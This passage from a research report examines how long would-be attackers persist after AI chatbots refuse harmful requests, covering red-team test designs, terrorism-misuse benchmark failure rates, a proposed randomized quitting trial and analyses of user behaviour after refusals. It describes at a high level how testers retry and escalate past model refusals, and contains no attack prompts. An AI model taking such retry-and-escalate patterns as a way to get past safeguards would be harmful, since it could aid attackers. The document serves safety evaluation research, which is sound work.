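A test that scores a model's answer to a single question represents a person who asks once and accepts the reply, while one in which paid experts attack the model for weeks represents someone who keeps trying. Clymer and colleagues only simulate account bans for their red team, partly because testers who kept getting banned would spend less time looking for weaknesses. But simulating the bans also removes an obstacle that might make an ordinary attacker quit.

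Timed trials fall in between. In the earlier worked example, about 20% of the casual attackers would last the eight hours of RAND's hacking trial, and practically none would last the 156 hours of Active Site's trial. In the Elevate benchmark that Windeler and Rice describe, the researchers decide how long the simulated user keeps talking.

Many ordinary users send a chatbot more than one prompt. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of everyday chatbot use, 61.5% of conversations, and 80% of those about coding, included at least one follow-up prompt. Some of the conversations without a follow-up probably ended because the user was satisfied. But people also gave up on harmless tasks, including one who found it "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

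Developers could easily state which kind of attacker a test represents. The reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues covers the threat model, the active safeguards and the number of runs, but not how long the imagined attacker would keep trying. We would add that, along with what the tester was allowed to do after a refusal.

### One benchmark, several failure rates

In the pilot of its benchmark, published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The testers sent each prompt once, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt after a refusal (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Hadley calls the results a lower bound because an ordinary user would try again within minutes. The test was also in English only and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*).

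The results are a lower bound for someone who keeps trying. They could be too high for someone who stops after one refusal, because specialists wrote the questions and an angry novice might ask worse ones.

The published figures look inconsistent because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 32%, or "around a third" | Answers in the July test that gave usable help beyond a web search |
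| 57% | Answers in the July test that refused fully |
| 15 of 27 models (56%) | Models in the July test with at least one answer on explosives or on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public information |
| Three in five | Models that failed a later test of more than 130 models, reported in October |

Some news reports blurred these distinctions. DW's summary line said about a third of chatbots might help, although its article correctly applied the 32% figure to answers rather than chatbots. The headline of Kitson (2026), *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, rounds up the October result, which the text gives as 60%.

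The October figure is higher partly because a model could fail on a single answer. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. A model that gave such an answer to 0.5% of requests, independently each time, would have a 63% chance of failing over 200 requests (1 − 0.995^200).

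Results also depend on which models are tested. *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that every model stripped of its safeguards failed in October. If a hypothetical 30 of 130 models had been stripped, a 60% overall failure rate would mean a 48% rate among the rest. The July test included two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all that compliance counted as usable help, and each model received the same number of prompts, the rate of usable help from the other 25 would be a little under 30%.

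The 32% therefore applies more closely to someone who asks one of these models a single question, while the October figure applies more closely to someone who asks hundreds of questions and needs only one good answer. Neither test shows what people do after a refusal, because neither involved human users.

### A trial in which people can leave

Researchers can measure quitting only if volunteers are free to quit. We know of no uplift trial built this way, so we propose a design below. Its rules for conduct and analysis come largely from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

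Participants would work at home with an AI assistant on a long, dull and harmless task, such as tracing the owners of a fictional company through thousands of invented records. They could work for up to four hours over two weeks, and could switch at any time to short surveys at the same hourly rate. Leaving the task would therefore cost them only a small bonus for progress on it. Researchers would use a pilot to set the bonus so that some people leave and some stay.

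The researchers randomly assign each person to one of three versions of the assistant:

- It answers every request.
- It occasionally refuses a request.
- It answers every request, but occasionally makes the person wait until the next day.

The main outcome is how many hours people work before they quit, meaning they switch to the surveys and don't come back within the two weeks. The researchers also record what happened just before each person quit, and whether people who met a refusal tried again. For the group that waits, they need to record calendar time as well as working time, because a person may lose interest overnight, while not working.

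The paid alternative also lets researchers distinguish participants who give up the task and choose the surveys from those who disappear, possibly for an unrelated reason such as a broken computer.

Several published guidelines apply directly to uplift studies. Researchers should register their plan in advance, give all groups the same interface, and log active time, idle time and the number of requests. They should also analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, a rule called *intention to treat*. Someone assigned to the refusal group who quits after five minutes, before seeing a refusal, still counts in that group. Comparing only the participants who saw a refusal with everyone else would be misleading, because those participants had already stayed long enough to see one.

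The guideline that recommends attention checks and performance thresholds to remove careless participants needs changing. A bored participant who stops paying attention may be about to quit, and removing that person would discard evidence of the behaviour the trial is meant to measure.

### Reading the results as a survival curve

Medical researchers have long used survival curves to show what share of patients are still alive after a given time. The same method can show what share of people are still working on a task. The curve starts at 100% and drops whenever somebody quits.

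Suppose 100 people start and 20 quit in the first hour, so the curve falls to 80%. Ten others then lose their internet connection and never return. Of the 70 who remain, 14 quit in the second hour, which is 20% of them. The curve falls to 80% × 80% = 64%.

The ten who vanished are *censored*, meaning they lasted at least an hour but nobody knows how much longer they would have continued. Counting them as quitters would put the two-hour figure at 56%, and leaving them out from the start would put it at 62%. The 64% is right only if they would have quit at about the same rate as those who stayed. If some of them left because refusals frustrated them, 64% is too high.

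Finishing the task also censors a person's persistence, because they then have no reason to continue. When estimating success, Active Site's researchers censored people who quit, whereas a study of persistence would censor people who finish. An assistant that speeds up the work would produce more early finishers and make the groups harder to compare, so the stand-in task should be too long to finish.

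The curve usually flattens because the least patient people leave first. The table shows this effect for the worked example, which has 95 casual attackers and five committed ones.

| Time worked so far | People still going | Average further persistence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 hours |
| 10 hours | 18 | 142 hours |
| 20 hours | 7 | 368 hours |

The average in the example rises only because committed people make up more of the group, not because anyone becomes more patient. Slower quitting therefore doesn't show that progress has strengthened people's resolve, although that may also happen. For the same reason, the group that faces an obstacle in the tenth hour is more stubborn than the group that faces the same obstacle in the first.

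A short trial also provides very little information about the few committed people. After four hours, about 48 of the hundred people in the example would still be working, compared with 45 if all hundred were casual. No trial of ordinary size could reliably detect this difference, so the proposed trial could estimate how many people leave early but not how many would continue for a year.

### How many people the trial needs

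Suppose that 40% of people quit within four hours when the assistant never refuses, and that occasional refusals raise this to 60%. Researchers normally want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (the trial's *power*), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number needed in each group is:

n = [z₁√(2p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

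Here p₁ and p₂ are the two quit rates and p is their average. The constants are z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. With quit rates of 40% and 60%, the numerator is about 3.88 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is 97.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, because mistakes in a young field can set a bad precedent. This raises z₁ to 2.81.

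| Quit rates compared | Per group at 5% | Per group at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 165 |
| 45% and 55% | 392 | 665 |

Three groups of 165 make 495 people, plus extras to replace those who stop responding. That is more than three times as many as Active Site recruited, but each person would work for hours instead of weeks. If the difference between the quit rates were half as large, the study would need roughly four times as many people.

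It would be more useful to test whether refusals drive out impatient people more than patient ones, but according to an estimate in the guidelines, this takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect. To detect a difference as large as the one in the example, a study would need about 660 people per group, or nearly 2,000 in all.

The trial could also check the uplift model's assumption that all hours use up patience equally. Suppose 40% of people quit within four hours without refusals, and 60% quit within four hours with them. If the chance of quitting is constant over time, it would take about 7.2 hours without refusals for 60% to quit, so four hours with refusals would wear people out as much as 7.2 hours without them. If the refusals took up only 20 minutes of those four hours, each of those minutes would use up patience more than ten times as fast as a minute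 of ordinary work.

### What chat logs already show

AI companies hold records of what millions of people do after a refusal, but rarely publish them. The closest published figures come from an analysis by Kireyev (2026, *RAW*) of public logs of conversations with 15 models on two research platforms.

Kireyev's method relies on the inconsistency of models, which may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Which user gets refused is therefore partly random, much like assignment in a randomized trial. He compared how often refused users and answered users sent another message, adjusting for the prompt's content and an automated score of its risk.

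Thirteen estimates were precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The 17-point reduction was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it means that, on balance, refusals ended about one in six of the conversations in which they occurred. For later versions of GPT-4, the reduction fell to 13 and then 10 points.

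The effect also differed between groups of users. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal caused a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. We would expect this if people with risky requests are more persistent, but Kireyev shows only that the groups differed.

One group of GPT-3.5 users seemed to write more by 8 points after a refusal, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In their replies, 78% retried or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only conversations by different people, the increase fell to about 2 points, so a few persistent users had produced much of it.

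Counting conversations instead of people can make persistence look more common than it is. If 95 people ask once and five people ask 100 times each, the five account for 84% of the requests. A developer should therefore measure persistence per person, as far as it can link each person's accounts.

Whether a user sends another message is a poor measure of persistence. A user who gets an answer may stop because he has what he wanted, while a refused user may write again only to change the subject, or may leave for another chatbot. The risk filter was also broad, so most of these people were probably not planning any harm. When a model refuses almost every request, as it should with weapons, too few are answered to allow a comparison. Kireyev excluded one model from the main results because it refused 68% of its risky prompts.

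Other research on refusals measures users' opinions. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons in which users voted for the better of two answers. Kireyev reports that a refusal on ethical grounds cut a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. These votes show that users dislike refusals, but not whether they gave up after receiving one.

### Experts and case files

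Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of threat experts to fill this gap. The wording of the questions could matter a great deal, because experts in the cyberattack model described earlier disagreed less about probabilities than about quantities. We would therefore ask what share of a specified group would still be working after a day, a week and a month, rather than ask for average persistence, which a few extremely persistent attackers can skew.

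Experts could also predict the results of the quitting trial before seeing them. Experts who badly misjudge how soon paid volunteers quit a dull task may also misjudge how soon attackers give up, but accurate predictions would be little evidence that they can judge how long terrorists persist.

Case files cover people who meant to do harm, and they increasingly include chat logs, according to an expert quoted by DW who gave evidence to Britain's parliament. Timestamped logs could show how long a suspect kept trying after a refusal and whether he came back the next day. But Hadley warns that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. People who gave up early are mostly missing from these cases, as they are from the research on known plots.

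| Source | What it could measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting trial | How refusals and waits change when volunteers leave | Real grievances, and people who would persist for months |
| Provider logs | What users do next, and whether they return | Intent, moves to other tools and work away from the chatbot |
| Expert surveys | Rare attackers whom no trial can recruit | Evidence against which to check most of the answers |
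| Case files | Behaviour of people who meant harm | Those who stopped unnoticed, and recent models |

We would use the trial to measure the effect of an obstacle, the logs to measure how often users leave or return, and case files and experts to study the few committed attackers. We would not add the figures together, because each source covers different people.

### What volunteers can't reproduce

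A volunteer who quits the trial loses a few dollars, while a dismissed employee who gives up an attack feels he has let his old boss win. Researchers could partly reproduce the desire for status by publishing a ranking of the best performers, but a harmless task about company records would not reproduce humiliation or hatred.

Risk modelers therefore shouldn't use the trial's quit rates directly. The relative effect of an obstacle may carry over to real attackers better than the rates do, but this is a guess. Researchers could partly test it by randomly offering some participants a much larger bonus. If refusals had less effect as the bonus grew, we would expect them to have even less effect on a committed attacker.

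Researchers could also use psychological questionnaires about how often people act without thinking to find volunteers who resemble impulsive attackers. The scores are only a proxy, though, because they describe usual habits, and a normally patient person can still lose their temper. The time a volunteer spends on a short, dull exercise before the trial might better predict whether they quit. Whichever measure researchers use, they should take it before assigning the groups and balance the groups on it.

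Results from one task may not apply to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the population, task, comparison and period in each claim. For example, they could report that refusals made quitting more common among paid adults searching fictional records over two weeks, but they should not extend that finding to terrorists. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves AI trials.

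### What researchers may not do

Researchers must not recruit people who seem close to violence and then deceive, insult or frustrate them to see who gives up, even though this would make such a trial more realistic. The experiment could push someone towards an attack, and a participant can't consent on behalf of a victim. Screening volunteers for violent intent would also oblige researchers to act on what the volunteers disclosed.

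Studies with ordinary volunteers don't need deception. Researchers can tell all participants beforehand that the assistant may sometimes refuse or respond late, without revealing who is in which group. This warning may make refusals less annoying, so the trial could understate their effect. Participants should be able to leave the whole study, not just the task, without losing the pay they have earned.

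Experiments on a live chatbot are harder to justify. To compare refusing with answering, a company would have to answer some risky requests it would otherwise refuse, which Kireyev identifies as an ethical burden. A company could instead compare responses that all withhold the dangerous help, such as a short refusal and a longer one that offers support. It should still give crisis contact information to anyone who seems to be in danger, and an independent ethics board should review the plan.

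Former extremists are a safer source of evidence about grievance because the interviewer doesn't have to provoke anybody, though memory is unreliable. Simi and Windisch asked former extremists about the barriers to mass violence, and researchers could similarly ask volunteers what made them stop, how long they had been trying and what they did next. The Center for Countering Digital Hate avoided provoking anybody by having its own staff pose as angry teenagers, but staff can't show when a real teenager would quit.

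Readers need to know how many people quit and after how long. They don't need the wording that got past a refusal, and publishing it could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details of chemical and biological tests to an independent body, which would publish a statement about them. The same arrangement would let outsiders check a company's figures on persistence without access to anyone's conversations.
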